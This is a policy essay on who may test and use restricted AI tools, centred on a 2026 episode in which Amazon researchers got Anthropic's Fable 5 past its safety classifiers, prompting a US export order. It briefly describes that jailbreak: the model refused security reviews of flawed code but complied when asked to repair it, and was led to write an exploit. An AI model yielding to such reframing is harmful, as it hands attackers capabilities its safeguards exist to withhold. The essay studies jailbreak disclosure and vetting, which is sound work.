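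The first reason to admit testers employed by AI companies is that few people do this work. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) examines a defence against images altered to fool a classifier. The paper presenting that defence, which a leading security conference had accepted, reported over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change each pixel's brightness by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That result is impossible, because such an attacker can turn every picture the same flat grey, and a classifier choosing among ten digits will then be right about one time in ten. The conference's reviewers missed the error. Carlini, one of the four researchers who tested Glaze that year, changed one line of code and cut the accuracy to 0%.

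Carlini had by then broken more than 30 published defences. He thought hundreds or even thousands of other people could do the same, but that very few tried. A maker who turns away an AI company's researcher therefore can't assume that an equally able academic will do the test instead.

Company researchers may also have more computing power and know more about how real systems work. Someone who has prepared training data for an image generator knows how a company resizes, filters and labels scraped pictures, and can judge whether a cloak is likely to survive those steps, which an academic may have to guess.

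Keeping out testers employed by AI companies also achieves little if the company can download the tool, as it can with Glaze. Such a rule mostly excludes testers who are honest about where they work.

### How Amazon's report led to the Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026, one AI company's test of another's model led the US government to use export controls against a commercial AI model for the first time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was on general sale and had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests.

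Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that government, private and in-house testers had attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic's own documentation recorded a jailbreak by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute built it for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

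Amazon's researchers found another way past the safeguards in the first days after the release. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, sold Anthropic's models through its cloud service and also sold AI of its own. It told Anthropic about the finding, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another matter. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged Jassy to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and that the two spoke the same day. Jassy also said the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models were a concern.

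At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Amazon's reasons for testing Fable 5 remain unclear. A Politico source cited by Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would not discuss the matter, saying only that governments often seek its advice on security.

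The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter barring foreign nationals from using either model without government approval.

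US export rules treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and switched off both models for everyone that night.

### What the researchers had found

Most of what the public knew about the report that month came from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic had given a copy. Moussouris runs the security company Luta Security and had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to repair it. The researchers then took several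 manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate flaws. Moussouris thought such requests were ordinary defensive work, and that blocking them would make the model worse at fixing software. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) reports that she also told reporters the researchers had found no new flaws in real code.

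Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an *Atlantic* article that Willison (2026) quotes. But she received the report from the company it concerned, and her posts describe reading it but not repeating the tests. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report, so the letter shows how much they valued the model but is weak evidence about what Amazon had found.

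Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in its own comparison, weaker models could find the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do this too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic called Amazon's finding a borderline case. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak would unlock only some of those and nothing dangerous. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique did no more than that. This is questionable, because Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to write an exploit, which Anthropic lists among the high-risk activities the model should block. Anthropic's stronger argument is that an attacker could have got the same code from a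 weaker model.

### Why the government acted

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's reasons on 13 June, as Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) recounts. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the barrier between Fable 5 and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to repair the barrier or withdraw the model. He added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. This is a fair point because a company that calls a model too dangerous for the public can't easily dismiss a hole in the barrier around it.

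Officials also had reasons for the order that Amazon's tests could neither support nor refute. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The government and Anthropic were also in a legal dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, but Sacks said the dispute had nothing to do with the order.

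The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a weaker model. Moussouris had predicted this problem. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objects that most organisations affected by these refusals will never qualify for Mythos. Christopher Padilla, a former head of US export administration, blamed "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" for the episode, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s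 Mythos, Fable*.

### What a second team could have settled

CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for reported jailbreaks. Their staff would repeat the attack, try variations of it and test it on other companies' models before the government chose a response. In June, this process could have shown within days whether Amazon's technique worked reliably and whether it made attackers any more capable. Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 by the evening of the order, so a basic comparison evidently takes only hours. CAISI and the UK institute also had staff who could test such models.

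A second team could also have asked Fable 5 to repair code with flaws that Mythos 5 detects and weaker models miss. The public accounts don't include such a test. Amazon used known and planted flaws that weaker models could also find, so its tests couldn't show whether the same request would get Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. If Fable 5 had found the harder flaws, the government would have had a strong case for withdrawing it, but if its classifiers had intervened, Amazon's finding would have looked minor.

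No such test could have shown whether a Chinese group had used Mythos, or how far officials should trust Anthropic's choice of partners. The losing side might also have rejected the result. Kahn cites an unnamed source, quoted by Axios, who said the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and resented that Anthropic had consulted her. Anthropic could equally have doubted a verdict from CAISI, which belongs to the department that issued the order. AI companies and governments would do better to agree on reviewers before there is a finding to dispute, perhaps pairing CAISI with the UK institute or a non-profit laboratory. They also need a rule for what to do until the result arrives, such as temporarily blocking the requests in question.

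### A scale for rating jailbreaks

After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The early draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, has five levels from CJS-0 to CJS-4, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores.

| Criterion | What earns a high score |
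|---|---|
| Capability gain | Takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have, and speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Works on the first or second try, with little skill in prompting |
| Discoverability | Is already public or very easy to find |

A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain gets CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, its total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for example, the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak.

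Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell then, and no other tool could have, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner now detects the flaw, so attackers would gain nothing from it.

By Anthropic's figures, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same work. Anyone could have thought of the request, and it took little skill, which would have made the jailbreak much more serious if the missing test had shown that it unlocked Mythos-level abilities. The rating therefore depends heavily on how capability gain is measured, and the draft doesn't specify who measures it when the developer and the finder disagree. A developer who measures the gain alone can end the assessment by scoring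 it as zero.

The scale is not yet an agreed standard. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, proposed a rating system that also considers capability gains, scope and ease of use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likens it to CVSS, which security teams use to score ordinary software flaws. CNAS suggests scoring whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also while an AI agent carries out a long task. That seems worth adding, since a real break-in usually takes many steps. The companies drafting these scales will also have their own products rated on them.

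### When exclusion costs most

A gatekeeper should admit AI-affiliated testers when the expected benefit to users is greater than the expected help to attackers. In symbols, admission is worthwhile if:

(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *D* > *m* × *L*

Here *q*₀ is the chance that testers without AI-company ties will find a serious weakness and warn users in time, and *q*₁ is the same chance when AI-affiliated testers are included. *D* is the harm that an early warning would prevent. *m* is the chance that admitting AI-affiliated testers gives attackers something they would not otherwise have had, and *L* is the harm the attackers would then do.

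Suppose unaffiliated testers have a 50% chance of finding a cloak's weakness in time, and adding company researchers would raise that to 70%. If an early warning would keep 10,000 artists from posting work the cloak fails to protect, admitting the company researchers protects 2,000 more artists on average. Suppose admitting them also creates a 5% chance of a leak that affects 20,000 artists, for an expected harm of 1,000 artists. The benefit is larger, so the maker should admit them. But if equally skilled academics already have the same access, company researchers might add only two percentage points. The benefit would then be 200 artists, which is less than the expected harm, and the maker should keep the company researchers out.

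These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any cloak or model, but the formula still helps identify which facts matter. Excluding these testers does the most harm when few other people have their skill, because *q*₀ is then low. *q*₀ is also low when the maker controls publication, because the maker can keep a weakness quiet and leave users unwarned. *D* is large when users can't check the maker's claims themselves, as artists usually can't. If the testers are admitted, a leak does the most harm when nobody can repair it, but *m* is small if attackers can already get what the tester would see.

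### A cloak, a jailbreak dataset and a restricted model

For an image cloak, the answer depends on whether the tester wants the application or its source code. A maker who offers a free application can't realistically keep AI companies from testing it, and should welcome their published results. A company researcher who reports that a cloak fails helps artists, even if the report also helps the researcher's colleagues. Source code is riskier to share, so the maker should offer it to unaffiliated testers first, and to company researchers only if nobody else can do the work.

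Excluding testers employed by AI companies is harder when they work in teams with academics. One of the four people who tested Glaze in 2024 was from Google DeepMind. A maker who refused to give that researcher the code would also have to refuse the three academics, or trust them not to share it with their teammate.

The case for admitting AI company employees is stronger for jailbreak datasets. Companies need to see working jailbreaks to block them, and a company has little to gain from attacking its own model. Excluding its staff would mostly exclude the people who can fix the model. Hidden test questions like those of MLCommons are an exception, because developers might train on them. A company's employee could help write such a test but shouldn't see the final questions.

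A restricted model that can hack falls in between. Users can't check its safeguards, and its maker decides who gets access, so excluding all outside testers would seriously weaken verification. But some able testers don't work for AI developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. If such groups get the same access a rival company would, and can publish what they find, excluding the rival's testers weakens verification only slightly.

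Several rivals already belong to Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5, so a rule against testers employed by AI companies could not have prevented Amazon's test.

### Alternatives to exclusion

Declaring interests is the easiest safeguard, but it would have helped little in June. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was already public and didn't show which way Amazon might lean, because Amazon stood to lose from the shutdown as an investor and gain from it as a competitor. Readers who know about a conflict can be more cautious, but they still need evidence about whether the finding is right. Declarations help more when testers choose what to study, because readers can then spot a pattern, such as a company publishing ten failures of its rivals' models and none of its own.

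Agreed disclosure terms would have been more useful. Amazon told both Anthropic and the government within days of the release, and no rule required Anthropic to answer by a deadline or Amazon to wait. Such rules exist for ordinary software flaws but mostly not for jailbreaks. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes AI companies that listen to reports but dispute how serious they are, set their own repair schedules and don't promise to act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests many developers' models before release, so outsiders without such contacts probably have a harder time.

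Better terms could give a developer a few days to confirm or dispute a jailbreak, and then let either side ask a second team to check it. A tester who saw criminals already using the jailbreak could warn the government at once. A safe harbour alone would not settle a dispute about what a finding means.

A maker can also invite testers to work on its own premises, where they can inspect code or a model's parameters without taking copies away. This access helps because black-box tests can miss a lot. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers with white-box access can mount stronger attacks, study how a model reaches its answers and find out what abilities further training would bring out. It also calls for companies to tell auditors how they trained and deployed the model, and suggests technical, physical and legal safeguards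 to reduce the risk of leaks.

More recent results suggest that outside testing is better at finding failures than at ruling them out. CNAS reports that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. One such success shows that a safeguard can fail. FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 within its test is much weaker evidence that nobody can, because a team with white-box access might succeed. Casper and colleagues want auditors to state what access they had, so that readers can judge how strong the evidence is when a test finds no failures.

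Testing on site can prevent copying of files, but a company researcher who spends a week reading a cloak's code will still leave with a good understanding of its weaknesses. On-site testing therefore suits unaffiliated experts, or a rival's staff when the main worry is theft of the model itself. The host also controls the testers' time and equipment, so the terms should guarantee enough of both.

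Having a second team reproduce the result is the most effective way to reduce the effect of a tester's conflict of interest, because readers no longer have to trust the first team. It works only if the second team gets the same material. When Carlini reported the flaw in the conference paper, its authors added a component that the paper had not described. After Carlini broke that too, they said they had another fix. Six emails over six weeks produced no code or description of that fix, and the conference's organisers couldn't get them either. When the code arrived, Carlini broke it with another one-line change.

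Someone therefore needs the power to demand a fixed version of the tool and a full account of the attack. A conference can make both a condition of acceptance, and a large customer can write them into a contract. Since June, Anthropic has promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to share later fixes for testing. The promise is voluntary, covers only one company, and largely leaves Anthropic and the government to decide what to tell the public.

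Guaranteeing testers the right to publish would address that. The agreement should bind the tester's employer as well as the tool's maker, because either may want to suppress a result. It could allow a fixed delay for repairs before publication and let the maker ask testers to leave out a working attack, but give neither company a veto over the finding itself. The guarantee can't force a company to investigate something it would rather not know, which is another reason to have unaffiliated testers as well.

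In the Fable 5 dispute, keeping Amazon's report secret did little to stop attackers from learning the technique, because newspapers printed the wording of the crucial request within days. Outsiders still did not know the details of the tests, such as which code the researchers had used and how many attempts they had made, so they could not check whether Amazon, Anthropic or the government had described the danger correctly.

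## How well can vetting separate defenders from attackers, and who should run it?

Refusing everyone from a particular employer is a crude kind of vetting. Most gatekeepers assess applicants individually and still admit some attackers and reject some defenders. Outsiders don't know how often AI companies make either mistake, but an invented example can show when vetting is worth doing and which mistakes do the most harm.

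### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people apply to use an AI model that finds software flaws, and 100 of them are attackers and the rest are defenders. The gatekeeper's checks reject 90% of the attackers and 10% of the defenders. The gatekeeper therefore admits 8,910 defenders and 10 attackers, and turns away 990 defenders. Each admitted defender adds a benefit *b*, and each admitted attacker does harm *h*.

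The table compares vetting, admitting everybody, and inviting 200 defenders whom the gatekeeper already trusts. It is based on the generous assumption that none of the 200 is an attacker.

| Scheme | Defenders admitted | Attackers admitted | Net benefit | Worthwhile while |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everybody | 9,900 | 100 | 9,900*b* − 100*h* | *h* < 99*b* |
| Vet applicants | 8,910 | 10 | 8,910*b* − 10*h* | *h* < 891*b* |
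| Invite a short list | 200 | 0 | 200*b* | Always |

Vetting does more good than harm if the damage one attacker does (*h*) is less than 891 times the damage one defender prevents (*b*), but it also has to be better than the other two options. Compared with admitting everybody, it keeps out 90 attackers and loses 990 defenders, so it is better only if *h* is above 11*b*. Compared with the invitation list, it adds 8,710 defenders and 10 attackers, so the list is better if *h* is above 871*b*.

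More generally, let *m* be the malicious share of applicants, *s* the share of attackers that the checks stop and *r* the share of defenders they wrongly reject. Vetting is worthwhile while:

*h* / *b* < (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*) / [*m*(1 − *s*)]

The answer depends heavily on how many applicants are malicious (*m*), which the gatekeeper can only guess. If 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants were malicious, the same checks would admit 8,100 defenders and 100 attackers, and the limit would fall from 891*b* to 81*b*. The 90% success rate is also a guess, and the MIT test of DNA companies showed that checks can look strict on paper but stop very few people.

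Rejecting defenders can do more harm than admitting attackers, though gatekeepers tend to worry most about the attackers they miss. If the harm from each attacker (*h*) is 50 times the benefit from each defender (*b*), the ten attackers do harm worth 500*b*, while the 990 rejected defenders would have added 990*b*. The gatekeeper would gain more by catching the last ten attackers than by admitting every rejected defender only if *h* were above 99*b*.

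Defenders also differ in how much they contribute. Inviting the maker of a widely used operating system protects far more people than admitting a small consultancy. If the 8,710 extra defenders were worth only a tenth of *b* each, the list would be the better choice once *h* passed about 87*b*. Wrongful rejections may also fall mostly on one group, and the 990 could include nearly every independent researcher who applied.

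### When attackers have other tools

*h* should include only the extra harm that the tool makes possible. Suppose an attacker could do harm worth 2,000*b* with the restricted model and 1,500*b* with a model that anyone can download. Then *h* is 500*b*, and vetting is better than the invitation list. If the downloadable model improves until it allows harm worth 1,995*b*, *h* falls to 5*b* and the gatekeeper should admit everybody.

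Defenders can also use the free model, which lowers *b*. If *h* and *b* fall by the same proportion, the best choice stays the same. A free model favours open access only if it reduces *h* by a larger proportion than *b*. That is plausible, because a bank may take months to approve a new model or refuse to use a Chinese one, while a criminal can start using it the same day.

The security professionals who asked the US government to lift its June order also said in their letter that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Many signers said they regularly used other models for security work. Still, Mythos Preview had a clear lead on the US government test described earlier, so it probably offered attackers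 something extra. That lead shrinks within months, so a gatekeeper who chose a short list in April should have reconsidered it by autumn.

### What the sum leaves out

The example gives each attacker one attempt. If a rejected attacker can keep applying under new names, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, seven attempts give a 52% chance of getting in. A careful gatekeeper will recognise some repeat applicants, but a criminal group can recruit new people to apply.

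An attacker who steals an approved user's login avoids vetting. Anthropic's and OpenAI's login rules make such theft harder, but they don't help if the approved user is the attacker.

Insiders are difficult to catch because they usually have clean records when they join, as Ivins apparently did. AI companies also have to worry about their own staff and suppliers, because an attacker may not need to apply as a customer. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that OpenAI had discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI then arrested.

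People and firms can also change after they pass vetting. A tester may leave a security company for a criminal group. A foreign government may buy the company or pass a law that gives it access to the company's work. Approved users may resell what they have, which Anthropic's rules for testing firms are meant to prevent. Approval that expires after a year or two would catch some of these changes, though repeat checks take up honest users' time.

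The sum also assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of attackers admitted, but one leak can supply any number of attackers, as happened with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. If each approved user has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking a copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 2% with 200 users and 59% with the 8,920 people whom vetting admits. This is a reason to be much more careful with downloadable files than with a model on a company's own servers, because customers never receive a copy of the model and the company can close their accounts.

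### A reported failure at Project Glasswing

In April 2026 a small group reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* says the group communicated on a private Discord channel and guessed the model's web address. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member was an Anthropic contractor. The group had also used information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

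Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

If the report is accurate, Anthropic could have chosen every Glasswing partner perfectly and still lost control of the model. Cal-CSIC (2026), California's cybersecurity centre, describes the project as limiting the model to secure partner and supplier environments with strong access controls, but the group reportedly got in through one of those suppliers. A web address that follows a company's usual pattern is also hard to keep secret, because anyone who learns the pattern can guess it. Kerckhoffs's rule also implies that a company should assume outsiders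 know where its model is and rely on permissions it can withdraw from each person.

### Watching users after admission

Admission checks mostly establish who applicants are and what they have done before. Monitoring can reveal how people use the tool, including a thief who has taken over an honest user's account. But monitoring works only if the gatekeeper hosts the tool, so it can't cover a downloaded jailbreak dataset or a copy of an image cloak's code.

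Suppose monitoring in the worked example flags 90% of the attackers and 1% of the defenders. It would flag nine attackers and about 89 defenders, so reviewers would read the work of roughly ten innocent people for every attacker they found. If reviewers stopped each of the nine attackers after half the harm that attacker would have done, total harm would fall from 10*h* to 5.5*h*. Vetting would then be worthwhile as long as *h* was below 1,620*b*, up from 891*b*.

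A gatekeeper could instead rely on monitoring and make admission easier. Suppose a lighter check stops half of the attackers and rejects 1% of defenders, admitting 9,801 defenders and 50 attackers. With the same monitoring, the attackers do harm worth 27.5*h*. The lighter check beats strict vetting with monitoring only while *h* is below 40.5*b*. Light checks suit a tool that does moderate harm slowly, but are a poor choice when an attacker could do most of the damage in the first hour, before anyone reviews the monitoring alert.

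Monitoring burdens the 89 innocent users, some of whom will have promised clients to keep their work confidential. A company can reduce this burden by having software do the first review and by deleting records after a fixed period.

Monitoring by the company that controls access is a bigger problem for researchers who look for holes in the safeguards on that company's own model. The company could learn of a finding early, change the model and then tell reporters that the result is out of date. For this kind of research, an outside body could hold the records and tell the company only about signs of a real attack. The company would then be slower to respond to an emergency, so this arrangement suits tests that take place away from real customers and systems.

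### Who could run the checks

An AI company that vets its own users can act quickly because it knows what its model can do, sees how people use it and can close an account at once. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their tiers within months, faster than legislatures usually act. But a company's commercial interests may lead it to favour large customers, keep out critics or refuse a rival's product, and rejected applicants may have nowhere else to complain.

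Soon after Glasswing launched, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, made a broader objection. He said it made no sense that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*). The first companies on Anthropic's list were all American. The Bank of England had to press for access for British banks, and many European regulators and executives were still waiting. Concern about Mythos dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

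Bengio's objection would stand even if Anthropic had chosen its partners well, because people left off the list had no say in a decision that affected them. He proposed an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), along with international cooperation that includes China. The comparison with medicines is useful but incomplete, because the FDA decides which drugs companies may sell, while state boards license the doctors who prescribe them. If a regulator approved AI models, somebody would still need to decide who may use the dangerous ones.

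A professional or industry body could do the vetting. Security researchers often know which of their peers are skilled and trustworthy, including those with no employer. If several AI companies accepted the body's approval, a researcher would need only one check. Longpre and colleagues similarly suggested that universities or non-profit groups approve testers. The main objection is that established firms could use such a body to keep out newcomers, especially if they also paid for it. An attacker who fooled the body once could also use every participating company's models.

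An independent custodian, such as the one that holds the sensitive data from Microsoft's DNA screening study, has no product to sell. Independent custody works well for material that someone can hand over, such as a cloak's source code. It works less well for a model on a company's servers, because the company can change the model or cut off access whatever the custodian decides. The custodian also needs a funder that does not want to influence its decisions.

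Governments can search criminal and immigration records, compel companies to cooperate and give rejected applicants a right to go to court. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, and organisations including Consumer Reports and FAR.AI urged the Senate to have the government set binding safety standards for advanced AI (ARI, 2026). They also wanted independent audits to be mandatory, because companies decide how much they disclose voluntarily. FAR.AI tests models, so such a law could bring it more work, but voluntary promises are weak because the company that made one can usually withdraw it.

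The main objection to government control is that officials may use it arbitrarily or for their own purposes. After the June order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company needed the government's permission to restore Mythos to selected organisations (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). In August, senators asked the administration which legal powers it intended to use for such restrictions, and which officials decided on a model's release, its use by foreign nationals and access for particular customers (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Applicants will find it hard to appeal if even senators don't know who makes these decisions.

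The government also has its own interests, as it does with flaws in cryptography. An official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found weaknesses in classified US systems. An agency with such weaknesses in its systems has good reasons to keep the model from others, and some of those reasons have little to do with whether an applicant is trustworthy.

Staffing is another limit. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for governing advanced AI, points out that a requirement for government approval is only as effective as the agency behind it, so CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every major release. The institute also notes that only about five companies build the most advanced models, so government testing might be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

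An agency can feasibly inspect five companies, but not hundreds of thousands of users. Under the new US policy on DNA, the government tests the suppliers, and the suppliers check their customers. The work of vetting AI users could be divided in a similar way. An AI company could make the everyday decisions under rules it did not write, while the government reviewed appeals and handled the few most dangerous kinds of access.

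### What the US bills would change

Anthropic has also sought a process set out in law. In October it was circulating a draft federal AI bill among lawmakers, and *Politico* obtained and published the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. A company can sincerely want clear rules and still prefer ones that suit its business, so its support for a legal process is weak evidence of how strict that process would be.

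By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Control over release |
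|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards |

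The SAFE AI Act would give outside testers the closest view, because government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and again before release. Testing before internal use matters because a model with strong hacking skills can do damage before any customer has it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also promises due process, civil penalties and emergency powers for serious and immediate dangers. A final bill that explained how a company could challenge an emergency order might prevent another dispute like the one in June.

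Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, which Trahan released in November, it relies on private testers. Their independence would depend on who chooses and pays them. An earlier House draft, from June, would have had CAISI license such organisations, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Developers would have paid $1 million for each violation. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objected that the audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets. A confidentiality agreement can address much of that concern, provided it still lets auditors publish failed tests.

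The July version of the U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), required developers' safeguards to be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is the comparison between *b* and *h* on a much larger scale, and it raises the same question of who estimates each. A developer's estimate of its own model's benefits needs at least as much checking as its estimate of the risks.

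These proposals mainly govern whether a company may release a model and who tests it first. They do much less to settle which defenders may use a restricted model or what an applicant must prove. One provision in the June draft did address access. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would have required AI companies to give US developers of critical open-source software access to models that can find and fix flaws. This would help volunteers who can't pay for a subscription, but many important projects have maintainers in other countries, and a flaw in their code affects American users too.

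Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency powers would begin almost immediately. If Chinese models stay only months behind, attackers will have downloadable equivalents of today's restricted models long before then. Other measures may arrive sooner. A White House group called the Super Intelligence Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in November California proposed independent monitors inside AI laboratories. An auditor whom the company hires and can dismiss is not fully independent, but may still notice things that nobody outside the company could.

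### How to judge a vetting scheme

Applicants and the public can judge a vetting scheme by six features, whoever runs the checks. None of the AI companies' programmes clearly has all six, but each feature exists somewhere.

| Feature | Where it exists | Where it is weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Anthropic lists conditions for each tier of its security programme | Anthropic announced its life sciences programme without specifying what applicants must prove |
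| Reasons for decisions | The US Copyright Office explains why it supports or opposes each exemption | In 2024, five of seven AI companies gave users no reasons for enforcement decisions |
| Appeal | People whom the US select agent programme refuses can ask for a review | Anthropic lets security applicants reapply, but makes the second decision itself |
| Time limits | FBI approval to handle select agents normally lasts three years | Artists waited weeks or months for WebGlaze, with no fixed deadline |
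| Places for unaffiliated researchers | OpenAI admits individuals to both Daybreak tiers | Anthropic's Red Team Access is for organisations only |
| Outside audit | NIST will run mock attacks on DNA suppliers under the new US policy | AI companies mostly check their own admission decisions |

Published criteria let honest applicants prepare and make favouritism easier to spot, but they also show attackers which documents to forge. A gatekeeper can limit this risk by publishing what it requires, such as a client reference from the past year, without revealing how it detects a false one. Similarly, it can tell a small firm that it was rejected because its reference did not reply, which lets the firm fix the problem. But a full explanation of why a document looked forged would help the forger make a better one.

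An appeal is useful only if someone who had no part in the first decision reviews the case. Outside reviewers would be best, though a large company could start with its own uninvolved staff. People who suddenly lose access need a faster process than new applicants do, because a tester may be halfway through a client's investigation. The gatekeeper can suspend an account immediately when it suspects an attack, but it should still give the user an answer within a few days.

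The gatekeeper's decisions should have deadlines, as should users' approvals. Anthropic so far has only targets. The restriction should also be reviewed, because the case for it weakens as attackers get similar tools. The terms for the Microsoft team's data allow for such a review.

Most vetting relies on an employer's reputation, so unaffiliated researchers need another way to qualify. A gatekeeper could accept a record of responsibly reported flaws, a sponsor who shares responsibility, or a supervised trial. Reserving places for these researchers would also help independent verification, because they are among the few users with no commercial interest in the result.

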